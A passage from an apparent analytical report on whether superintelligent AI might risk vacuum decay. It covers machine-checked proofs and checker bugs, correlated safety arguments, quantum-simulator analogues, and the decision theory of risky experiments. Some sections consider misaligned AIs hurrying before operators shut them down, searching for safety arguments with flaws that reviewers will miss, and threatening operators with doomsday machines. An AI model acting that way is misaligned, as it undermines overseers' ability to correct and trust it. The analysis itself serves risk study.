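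That 0.15% may be easier to defend than Ord and colleagues allow. Even if the argument about white dwarfs were mistaken, stable black holes could exist only if gravity became strong at the LHC's energies and Hawking radiation failed to occur. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for arranging their case in layers, so that each argument matters only if the previous one fails. The safety case for a stranger experiment might have fewer layers.

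### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A superintelligence could remove nearly all calculation errors by writing its argument as a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Until recently, this took too much labour for most purposes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people needed about 20 work-years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

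On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check that found the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

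Rubinstein has also been writing an account of the proof for human readers. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen statements without proof. So people can now be sure that a theorem is true before they understand why. A civilization might likewise have a verified safety proof that no human in it could follow, and people would have to judge it by the statement it is meant to prove.

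Stating a safety theorem correctly in formal code can be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement in the code is false and no proof of it would compile. An error in a safety theorem could be harder to notice. If the definition of a dangerous bubble left out some dangerous ones, the theorem might be true and provable without showing that the experiment is safe.

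Long definitions make such errors more likely. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A theorem about an accelerator would need definitions of the fields, the machine and the disaster. Reading an accompanying explanation is no substitute for checking them. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof published with it. The machine-checked theorem can still be correct, but anyone who read only the written proof read a different argument.

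Removing calculation errors doesn't make the theory or the model any less likely to be wrong. If theory, model and calculation each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the argument as a whole has about a three in a thousand chance. A perfect calculation would reduce that to about two in a thousand.

### Correct proofs from wrong premises

Formal proof has begun to reveal mistakes in physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a standard result from a widely cited 2006 paper to a library of formalized physics. The 2006 paper was about theories with two Higgs fields instead of one. Here "stability" means that the potential has a lowest possible value, not that our vacuum can't decay.

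The potential can be written as

V = K J_2 + K^2 J_4

where K measures the overall size of the fields, while J_2 and J_4 depend on their relative proportions. When J_2 is negative and J_4 positive, the lowest value for given proportions is −J_2^2/(4J_4). It isn't enough for this to be finite for each choice of proportions, because the values could get lower without limit from one choice to the next. Tooby-Smith proved the correct condition: J_4 must never be negative, and a single number c must satisfy J_2^2 ≤ 4cJ_4 wherever J_2 is negative. Lean also confirmed a counterexample to the 2006 paper, a potential that met its condition but had no lowest value.

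The mistake affects only borderline cases, and Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work. But it had gone unnoticed for 20 years, and this was one of the first physics papers anyone had tried to formalize. Tooby-Smith had picked it because it seemed easy and probably correct.

Lean could find this mistake because it was mathematical. The library derives the consequences of an assumed potential, but it doesn't establish whether nature has that potential. A machine-checked version of Kelvin's calculation would have had no mathematical errors, but its estimate of the Earth's age would still have been more than 100 times too low. Similarly, a superintelligence might prove that an experiment could not start vacuum decay if the Standard Model held up to the Planck energy, but the proof would not show that the model holds up to that energy.

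Expert review is the usual defence against bad models and premises, but it can miss flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that years of expert review had missed the weakness. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to halve the strength of HAWK's keys.

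Human review therefore probably misses more flaws than reviewers think, and an AI could find some of them. But there may be no harmless way to test a suspected flaw in a safety argument, as cryptographers can by trying out an attack. And if a superintelligence has already checked its own argument, there may be no more capable reviewer to catch what it missed.

### Adding more arguments

Several independent arguments are safer than one. Suppose a civilization wants to meet Kent's limit of 10^−15 per year. Suppose also that disaster would have one chance in a thousand if all its safety arguments failed. If each argument fails one time in a thousand, independently of the rest, it needs four:

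10^−3 × (10^−3)^4 = 10^−15

The stricter limit for a civilization of 10^20 people, 5 × 10^−26, would take eight.

Now suppose there is also one chance in a million of a shared flaw that would ruin every argument at once.

| Number of arguments | Risk if they fail independently | Risk with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 | 10^−6 |
| 2 | 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 3 | 10^−12 | 10^−9 |
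| 4 | 10^−15 | 10^−9 |

Because the arguments might share a flaw, adding a fourth hardly lowers the risk, which remains a million times too high. To lower it to 10^−15, the civilization would have to be sure that the chance of a shared flaw was well below one in a trillion.

If an experiment were fatal, every argument for its safety would be wrong. A superintelligence would therefore need to estimate how likely the arguments would all be to look convincing anyway, which depends on what they have in common. Most calculations of the vacuum's lifetime use Coleman's method, for example, so a mistake in the method would affect all of them. Copies of one AI would tend to overlook the same things. Even differently designed AIs might have learned the same errors from the same physics papers.

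Lean's own checking software has had such a joint failure. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in arithmetic, produced with an AI's help. Lean's kernel, the program that decides whether a proof is correct, accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately in a different language. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect an expression, and nanoda wrongly accepted the same expression. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had adapted that part of the kernel's code.

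If two checkers each wrongly accepted one proof in a thousand at random, both would accept the same bad proof about one time in a million. That calculation doesn't apply if someone searches for a proof that both will accept. An AI that wanted permission for an experiment could search for safety arguments in the same way, and might find one whose flaw all the reviewers would miss. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in the Lean proof checker without being asked to.

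Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura described several. An AI-assisted search had found more errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

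Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that compiler bugs could still cause trouble. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language to guard against those bugs.

Researchers can also make safety arguments more independent, so that a single mistake is less likely to undermine them all. Giddings and Mangano combined a theory of how black holes evaporate with the observed ages of stars, and few mistakes would affect both. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people reproduce each result, and setting a "red team" that tries to demonstrate a danger against a "blue team" that tries to assess the risk objectively. A civilization with many AIs could do this on a large scale,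 preferably using AIs built by different groups and with nothing to gain from the experiment.

### Testing the theory itself

Only observation can show whether the premises are right. Natural collisions provide some evidence, but only up to energies of 10^11 or 10^12 GeV, and they never bring a thousand particles together in a synchronized way.

A civilization could also increase the energy of its experiments in small steps and compare each result with its predictions before continuing. Harmless runs alone would be weak evidence of safety, because after n of them one can be 95% confident only that the risk per run is below about 3/n. Showing in this way that the risk is below 10^−15 would take about 3 × 10^15 runs, and each would expose everyone to the danger.

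The measurements from each step would be more useful. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters of the same kind. Vacuum decay has no smaller version, because a single critical bubble is enough to start it, but there could be warning signs. If an inward Higgs wave fell just short of Strumia's threshold, experimenters might detect the wave that came back out and learn, without causing decay, that the potential turns downward. But in Strumia's electron-beam simulation, a source only about 10% stronger than a harmless one caused decay, so even steps of that size could be too large.

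Laboratory analogues are much safer. Vodeb, Desaules and colleagues (2024), in *Stirring the false vacuum via interacting quantized bubbles*, used a quantum annealer, a machine whose superconducting circuits behave like tiny magnets that can point up or down. They linked 5,564 of these in a ring, started with all of them pointing up, and reversed a magnetic field so that pointing down had less energy. The all-up state had become a false vacuum. A bubble is a run of n magnets that have flipped. If J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours, the two ends of the bubble cost an energy of 4J, while a field of strength h gives back 2hn. The two are equal when

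h = 2J/n

so each field strength should favour bubbles of one size. In the experiment, which appeared in a journal in 2025, bubbles of one to six magnets were most common near the predicted field strengths, and the largest bubble had 306. But according to the team's model, a large bubble cannot grow by itself. It can only take magnets from a neighbouring bubble, whereas Coleman's bubble grows on its own.

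The follow-up, *Resonant false vacuum decay in two dimensions on a 4000-qubit quantum annealer* (Humar, Desaules and colleagues, 2026), gave a different result. The team arranged the magnets in a two-dimensional grid and flipped one of them. At a suitable field strength, a branching region of flipped magnets spread from it at a nearly constant speed, growing about a thousand times faster than new bubbles formed. Whether an isolated bubble grows therefore depends on the number of dimensions and the details of the grid, so neither experiment shows whether one would grow in three-dimensional space without a grid.

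Chao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Probing false vacuum decay and bubble nucleation in a Rydberg atom array*, a paper revised in March 2026, tested the decay rate. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, they trapped 16 or 24 rubidium atoms in a ring and used lasers to put every other atom into a highly excited state. This pattern was the false vacuum, and the opposite pattern had less energy. Theory predicts a decay rate of

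γ ∝ e^(−λV/Δ)

Here V is the interaction between neighbouring excited atoms, Δ is the strength of the field that favours one pattern over the other, and λ depends on the other settings. A smaller Δ requires a larger bubble, so decay is slower. The measured rates were the same for both ring sizes, but they did not follow the formula when Δ was small.

Chao and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the starting state, a simple alternating pattern that is close but not identical to the true metastable state. When they prepared the metastable state more carefully, it decayed more slowly at the two settings they compared. In their computer simulations, its decay followed the formula over four powers of ten. This matters for artificial vacuum decay because an experimenter's apparatus would disturb the vacuum, so a formula for the undisturbed vacuum might be badly wrong.

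Bubbles in the ring can't keep expanding until they fill it, because energy is conserved, and the ring's atoms have no counterpart to the gravity that would matter in a real bubble. A superintelligence could presumably build better analogues, in three dimensions and without a grid, and use them to test its calculation methods on focused waves or hot debris. But the experimenters choose the energy landscape in any analogue, so they would have to study the Higgs field itself to find out what it does at 10^10 GeV.

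## What would a superintelligence gain from extreme physics experiments?

How much risk an agent will accept depends on what it hopes to gain. A superintelligence could want the results of a physics experiment without caring about physics for its own sake. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their makers counteract this. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), applies the argument even to a chess-playing robot, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, free energy and matter. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals because they are means to other ends.

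Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds better technology and many kinds of information to the list, but only where the benefits exceed the costs. The standard measure of what information is worth to an agent is

value of information = expected value of its best decision with the information − expected value of its best decision without it

A fact that never changes a decision is worth nothing by this measure, unless the agent values knowledge for itself.

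### Which decisions could new physics change?

New physics might provide more energy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light. Known physics therefore offers at least a 57-fold improvement on starlight. Converting all the mass to energy would be only about 18 times better than that, and small black holes might come close. Bigger gains would have to come from things nobody knows how to use. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, so learning to use them could multiply a civilization's resources by up to 50. Dark energy already accounts for 69% of the energy within reach, and its total amount grows as space expands.

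Physics also limits computing. Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the expansion of space keeps cooling the background radiation. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation, if hardware can work at such low temperatures. Saving energy for that long makes sense only if the vacuum will last, so a superintelligence would have a practical reason to study the Higgs potential. It could start with harmless measurements of the top quark.

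Faster ships would let a civilization reach more galaxies. The volume it can settle grows with the cube of the ships' speed, so going from 50% to 99% of the speed of light would let it reach almost eight times as many galaxies. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than 3%.

A civilization might also want to know what others could do to it. Nielsen points out that anyone who didn't know nuclear physics would find it absurd that a bomb could destroy a city by bringing together two inert pieces of material. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. If Strumia's electron beams could start vacuum decay, a civilization would need to control who built large accelerators. But an attacker could also learn what to build from a calculation that settled the question.

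### Curiosity

Some agents might want the knowledge for its own sake, as Lacki imagines the builders of Planck-energy accelerators would. There may be no new particles or forces between the energies of the LHC and the Planck energy, a possibility physicists call the "Nightmare Scenario". In that case, a civilization that wanted to unite gravity with quantum mechanics might see no alternative to building a Planck-energy accelerator.

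Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would be curious. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at choosing means to an end, which is compatible with almost any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. But designers could make an AI curious on purpose, or it could inherit the interests of a human mind it was copied from. Nielsen finds it very tempting, as a scientist, to prove that simple recipes for catastrophe exist, but thinks scientists should resist.

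A curious agent has a reason to be careful, since it cannot learn anything after destroying itself. That reason may weaken as the agent learns more. If an AI cared only about new discoveries and had answered every question except what happens at the Planck energy, a disaster would prevent few further discoveries.

### Why the gain may be small

*Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) explains that physics at everyday scales depends on only a few numbers, such as the masses of electrons and nuclei, regardless of what happens at much higher energies. Engineers can therefore build a bridge without knowing the theory of the strong force. This also makes the underlying theory hard to discover.

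A giant accelerator may have little practical use. Precise measurements at low energies might reveal any fact about high energies that affects ordinary matter, and a fact with no such effect cannot improve anything made of ordinary matter. An accelerator's results could still help with devices that themselves work under extreme conditions, such as engines powered by small black holes, but these are among the hardest to build.

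New physics can be very useful, as nuclear power shows. But nuclear power relies on nuclei, which are in everything around us and often last for billions of years, while most heavy particles decay almost at once. Nobody has found a practical use for the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered in 2012.

A superintelligence might also find the answers in safer ways. It could work out which theories of quantum gravity are consistent, though more than one might be. It could measure the expansion of space to learn how dark energy behaves. Lacki notes that hypothetical relics of the early universe, such as cosmic strings (thin, dense threads), might produce Planck-energy particles naturally, although existing searches tightly limit how common they could be.

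The energy required would not necessarily deter a civilization that expected to settle billions of galaxies. By Lacki's formula, ten times the collision energy requires a thousand times as much energy in total, and 1,000 informative proton collisions at the Planck energy would use up the mass of about 70,000 Suns. Ord estimates that at least 10^21 stars are within reach. Even if the civilization could convert only 5.7% of their mass into energy, the experiment would use less than three parts in 10^15 of that energy. Bostrom expects agents with open-ended goals to keep acquiring resources even when the returns diminish steeply, provided each step still gains more than it uses. They might treat knowledge in the same way.

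### How much risk would a small gain justify?

Let V be the value of the future to the agent that makes the decision. A successful experiment multiplies it by 1 + g, and a failure, which has probability p, leaves nothing. An agent that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, will run the experiment if

(1 − p)(1 + g)V > V, which gives p < g/(1 + g)

A gain of 0.1% would therefore justify any risk below 0.0999%, or about one in a thousand. That is more than 300 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, and a trillion times the yearly limit Kent derived from British radiation rules. In a civilization of 10^20 people, a one-in-a-thousand risk means 10^17 expected deaths.

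V cancels out, so the limit doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Kent's limit becomes stricter as the population grows because it counts only deaths. Under the linear rule, the gain grows with the loss, and extra resources can make up for the deaths.

A benevolent AI could reach the same conclusion. If it cared only about total well-being, it would accept almost a one in a thousand chance of losing everything for a permanent 0.1% improvement. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being should prioritize reducing the risk of extinction, but he weighs that risk against delays in technological development, not against permanent improvements.

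The gain g is an average over all possible outcomes of a successful experiment, so a very large but unlikely benefit can make up most of it. A one-in-a-million chance of multiplying all resources by 50 gives g = 49 × 10^−6, which would justify a risk of about one in 20,000. To show that the gain is negligible, one would have to rule out even very unlikely discoveries of this kind.

The rule also allows risks to add up. Suppose 1,000 experiments each offer a gain of 0.1% at a risk of 0.05%. The agent would run every one, although the chance of surviving them all is only 61%.

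If failure destroys only a fraction L of the total value, the limit rises to g/(g + L). For a planet that contains a millionth of everything the agent values, a gain of 0.1% would justify a 99.9% chance of losing the planet. Distance doesn't limit the loss from vacuum decay in the same way, because the bubble would travel almost as fast as news of the experiment. Galaxies too far away for the bubble to reach could never learn a successful experiment's result either.

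### The cost of waiting

The agent could study an experiment's risk before deciding whether to run it or give it up. The disadvantage of waiting depends on how quickly the agent loses resources in the meantime.

Light that leaves the Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. The expansion of space reduces this distance by about one light year for every year of delay. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

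3 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. This amounts to about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. Even a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of them, and 100 million years about 2%. By Ord's estimates, waiting a billion years would put roughly a fifth of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting ten billion would put four fifths out of reach. After about 150 billion years, a civilization could reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together.

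*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the maximum travel distance as shrinking with every delay. A thousand years of study would reduce it by a thousand light years, out of more than 16 billion.

The absolute losses from delay are still vast. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that we lose the potential for at least ten trillion human lives with each second of delay in settling our local supercluster. But Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that we should measure the loss as a share of our total potential. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's figures imply about 50 million years.

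Suppose an experiment offers a gain of 0.1%, but there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the theory behind it is wrong and the experiment is certain to cause vacuum decay. Running it immediately has an expected benefit of about 0.05%. If further study could show whether the theory was wrong, the agent would avoid the disaster and keep nearly the whole 0.1%. That additional 0.05% would justify waiting 2.5 million years, even if no ships left in the meantime. In practice, ships could leave immediately and receive the results later, so the agent would lose much less by waiting.

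Further study may never reveal a flaw that all the safety arguments share. Even so, a patient agent with no rivals has little reason to take the risk early.

### When waiting costs more

A nearby rival can give an AI a reason to rush a risky experiment. If the rival is certain to run the same experiment, and the experiment's safety depends only on the laws of nature, waiting will not prevent a disaster and will only let the rival have the results first. Two AIs might therefore both rush, even if both would prefer a million years of study. Bostrom notes that an AI without serious rivals would be free of such arms races. It might even avoid building dangerous machines because it could not be sure of staying in control of them.

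Distant rivals matter less. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that if we saw another civilization expanding, it would almost always limit our own expansion to some extent. But suppose two civilizations a billion light years apart expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, one that starts a thousand years late loses about 500 of the 500 million light years it would otherwise have covered in the other's direction.

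A superintelligence could also have reason to hurry if it might lose the chance to run an experiment. In some theories, dark energy grows denser until it tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms in a "Big Rip". Ord says that measurements put the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density within about 10% of −1. If the ratio were −1.1, a standard approximation would place the Big Rip more than 100 billion years away. Natural vacuum decay could come sooner. The fastest current rate that Kashyap and colleagues inferred from our survival is one decay per 3.7 billion years. Decay at that rate would slightly more than double the expected loss from waiting, but the loss would still be tiny. An AI that expected its operators to shut it down next year would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

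Heavy discounting can have the same effect. If the agent in the earlier example cares 1% less about results for each year of delay, a 69-year delay halves the benefit of a safe experiment. If the study takes longer than that, the agent is better off gambling at once. But such an agent would have little interest in an accelerator that took thousands of years to build, so discounting mainly encourages haste with quick, cheap experiments.

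Bostrom points out that people who count only the interests of those already alive may also favour speed, because those now living might otherwise die of old age before the benefits arrive. This reason would be much weaker in a civilization that had learned to stop ageing.

### Agents that are easily satisfied

The linear rule does not apply to an agent whose goal has an upper limit. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each recount makes success slightly more certain. But this holds only if it can acquire the extra resources without giving up anything it cares about.

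A dangerous experiment would cost it something. Let s be the probability that the AI will achieve its goal without the experiment. Even if the experiment made success certain, the AI would run it only if

1 − p > s, or p < 1 − s

If the AI is already 99.9999% sure of success, it will not accept a risk above one in a million from an extreme physics experiment. An AI that stops once its results are good enough might not consider such an experiment at all.

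But an AI with a limited goal can still accept large risks. If it has a 1% chance of success and the experiment would raise that to 2%, then g = 1 and the AI would accept any risk of destruction below 50%.

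## Would the wish to survive make a misaligned AI careful?

A misaligned AI could do people great harm without harming itself, for example by releasing an engineered virus while it went on running in its data centres. A vacuum decay bubble would destroy the AI along with everyone else, so even an AI that cares nothing for people has a reason not to start one.

Almost any long-term goal gives an AI reason to avoid causing vacuum decay and to stop others from causing it, even if the AI does not value its own existence. Suppose it only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. A vacuum decay bubble would destroy its existing paperclips, its factories, and nearly all the matter it could ever use to make more. A backup copy 1,000 light years away would last only 1,000 years longer, and no shelter could keep the bubble's wall out. Nothing could survive inside the bubble either, because its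 interior would collapse, as Coleman and De Luccia showed.

The argument is much weaker for disasters that destroy one planet. An AI with copies around other stars could make strangelets on Earth and lose very little. Even for vacuum decay, the argument implies only that the AI will weigh the risk against what it hopes to gain. The short story *An AGI's Repugnant Physics Experiment* imagines an AI that uses all the universe's available resources for fundamental physics, for a slim chance of expanding beyond the known universe. A comment on the story cites Anna Salamon's point that such an AI would gamble less if each additional share of the universe improved its physics by less than the one before.

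### Wrong beliefs about the risk

An AI that wants to survive can still destroy itself by mistake. It might prefer the simplest theory that fits its observations, and that theory might leave out vacuum decay. If a more complicated theory that includes decay makes the same predictions for every natural event, the AI could tell the two theories apart only by running an experiment that has no natural counterpart.

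A comment on Yudkowsky's *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008) argues that such hidden traps are unlikely, because the laws of physics would have to be needlessly complicated for one special arrangement of matter, never found in nature, to set off a runaway change. But in the Standard Model, the lower vacuum follows from the same few numbers that describe the known particles, with no separate rule for vacuum decay. Removing that vacuum would take an extra particle or force, which would make the theory more complicated.

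A preference for simple theories is dangerous only if the AI treats the theory it prefers as certain. Suppose it gives the simple theory a probability of 99%, and gives 1% to a rival theory in which its planned experiment would be fatal. Taking both theories into account, the risk is 1%, about ten times what a gain of 0.1% would justify under the linear rule, but the AI will see no risk if it ignores the rival theory.

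An AI that rules alone can take as long as it likes to check its theories. But it has no rival to point out its mistakes, and its copies will tend to share them.

### Goals that end soon

An AI that cares only about the next year loses nothing if a vacuum decay bubble arrives later. It would have no reason of its own to prevent an experiment more than one light year away, because the bubble could not reach it within the year. It could also leave a dangerous machine running after the year ends if switching the machine off took any effort.

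A nearby experiment would threaten the AI's results for the rest of the year, so the AI would start out fairly careful and become less careful as the deadline approached. On the last day, it would have only a day's results to lose. This would lead to a disaster only if the AI had something to gain before the deadline, even if only the time saved by skipping a safety check.

Even if it removed its rivals and ruled alone, an AI with a one-year goal would neglect all later dangers, and nobody else would have the power to deal with them.

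### Goals that destruction would serve

An AI whose only goal is to minimize something bad, such as the number of people in pain or of unanswered complaints, could reach zero by killing everyone. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, considers the wish to end immense suffering the most likely motive for destroying a galactic civilization. An AI built to end suffering might have no interest in its own survival.

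Vacuum decay would suit an AI that wanted to prevent suffering. The wall of the expanding bubble would cross a human brain in less than a billionth of a second, too fast to cause pain, and no life could arise inside the bubble afterward. The AI could not prevent suffering in more places by staying alive, because the bubble could reach any galaxy that its ships could. But to trigger the decay, it would have to believe that the future contained more bad than good by its own standard, and that it could not improve the balance another way.

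A sole ruler with this goal is the worst case, because nobody could stop it. If the ruler had almost any other long-term goal, it would be good protection against others with this goal. Stone wants any galactic government to prevent extreme suffering, partly because that would remove the motive for destruction. He also raises the possibility of a "back door" that would allow a galactic disaster if the government failed. The back door seems unwise, since anyone who captured it, or faked the conditions for using it, could destroy everything.

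### Destruction as a threat

An AI might want the ability to start vacuum decay without wanting to use it. It could demand that its operators or a rival give up control, and threaten to destroy everything if they refused. The threat is useful only if they believe it, and they have good reason to doubt it because the AI would be destroyed too.

Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty during the Cold War. Thomas Schelling proposed threatening a chance of disaster instead of certain disaster. Suppose one AI controls 10% of a galaxy's resources and its rival 90%, and each values the future in proportion to its share. The weaker AI threatens to run a machine that has a 1% chance of starting vacuum decay. Its expected loss is 0.1% of the galaxy's resources, but its rival's is 0.9%. The weaker AI has the advantage because it has less to lose, and its rival would do better to hand over 0.5%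 than to let the machine run.

To make the threat believable, the AI might build a machine it could not switch off, or change its own goals so that it really would carry out the threat. Either step could lead to vacuum decay by accident, for instance through a false alarm.

Stone suggests alien civilizations might learn to deter each other with doomsday machines. But a civilization 1,000 light years away could not learn of a new doomsday machine for 1,000 years, and might attack in the meantime. Deterrence also fails against anyone who welcomes destruction.

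A threat works only if a rival has something to give and believes the danger is real. A ruler without rivals has nobody to threaten, though a small group with the right equipment might still threaten it.

### Desperation

The wish to survive makes an AI careful only if it expects to survive, or at least to get some of what it wants. Suppose an AI is certain to lose a war unless it uses an untested weapon, which has a 10% chance of bringing victory and a 90% chance of starting vacuum decay. Let w be the value of defeat to the AI, as a fraction of the value of victory. It will use the weapon if

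0.1 > w

A misaligned AI will take the gamble if defeat is worth nothing to it, but will accept defeat if the winners' world would give it 20% of what it wants. Winners could therefore make themselves safer by leaving losers something they value, provided the losers trust them to keep their word.

An AI that already rules alone faces this choice only if it is about to lose its position. The most dangerous time may be while one AI is becoming the sole ruler, because all the others are losing.

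### When one is enough

Each of these exceptions might apply to only a few AIs, but a single bubble is enough. If n actors each have an independent chance p of starting one, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance for each actor (p) | 1,000 actors | 1 million actors | 1 billion actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
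| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

If all the actors are copies of one AI and always make the same decision, a million of them are no more dangerous than one. Relying on identical copies is normally risky because one flaw could disable them all. But with vacuum decay, one failure destroys everyone, so different AIs that decide separately can't serve as backups for each other. Different AIs are most useful for checking a decision before anyone acts on it.

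Actors do not have to be reckless for p to be high. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants what is best for all, but anyone can act alone. Suppose an experiment's true value is −1, and each member's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A member runs the experiment if its estimate is above zero, which has a probability of 16%. Because the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the experiment happens, the chance that somebody runs it is about 50% with four members and 97% with 20.

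One remedy is for each member to ask what it should believe if its own estimate were the highest. In an example where good and bad projects are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. AIs many light years apart could follow this rule without communicating, but they would have to guess how many others there were. Sharing evidence would also help, but the evidence might include instructions for starting vacuum decay.

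*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied majority opinion have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their rule might not have improved history overall. But people could survive the mistakes of past mavericks and learn from them. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that institutions often catch bad ideas later, as drug trials do. It adds that the curse matters most for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. A privately built giant accelerator could belong to all three categories.

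Misaligned AIs don't share a common goal, but most of them would want to avoid vacuum decay, so they could have reason to agree on a cautious rule for experiments. They would disagree, though, about how valuable an experiment's results were, and an AI that wanted destruction would ignore the rule.

### Would settling the stars make disaster inevitable?

Stone argues that if humanity spreads to many stars without an extremely effective government, somebody will almost certainly cause a galaxy-wide disaster eventually. In a comment on the post, Toby Ord calculates that in a galaxy with 100 billion independent star systems, each system's risk of causing such a disaster has to be below about 10^−13 per century to keep the total risk to 1% per century.

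The argument assumes that technology could trigger vacuum decay, but most respondents to *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* doubted that. Stone relies on the view that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas Finnveden replies that we can predict how a black hole of 10^100 kilograms would behave, yet nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

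Michael St Jules objects that the risks are not independent. If there is a 75% chance that a coin has two heads, the chance that it ever lands tails is at most 25%, however many times someone tosses it. Likewise, if there is a 25% chance that anyone can trigger vacuum decay, as *Destroying the universe* estimates, a billion civilizations cannot raise the total risk of triggered decay above 25%. Stone replies that a civilization could hardly distinguish a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time.

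Other commenters expect AIs to solve the problem before settlement has gone far, for instance by sending monitors with every ship. Stone uses "probably" to mean just over 50%. The argument is convincing only if vacuum decay is fairly easy to start and the settlements remain independent. If both are true, it is hard to see how billions of settlements could all avoid starting it for billions of years.

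### Bubbles chasing the settlers

Settlers could not escape a bubble just by travelling in opposite directions. Dan Keys points out in the same discussion that two ships leaving home in opposite directions, each at 70% of the speed of light, have a relative speed of 94% of the speed of light. A signal or a bubble can therefore still pass from one to the other. But a bubble that starts behind ships moving at almost the speed of light may never catch them. *Destroying the universe* models this pursuit on the scale of galaxies.

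The model uses distances that do not change as space expands. One unit is the farthest that light leaving home today can ever travel. Settlers spread at the speed of light, and some of the galaxies they reach start vacuum decay immediately. A bubble that starts at distance a from home destroys another galaxy at distance b from its starting point if

a + b ≤ 1

For a galaxy at distance r from home, the starting points that meet this condition fill an ellipsoid, which takes up (1 − r^2)/8 of the volume within reach. If N galaxies within reach start vacuum decay on average, the chance that this one survives is

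e^(−N(1 − r^2)/8)

On average, 95% of the galaxies survive if there is one bubble, and 64% survive if there are 10. When the number of bubbles, N, is large, the surviving share is about 12/N. With 1,000 bubbles, 1.2% survive, or about 240 million out of 20 billion. These are mostly the last galaxies the settlers reach, roughly 100 billion years from now.

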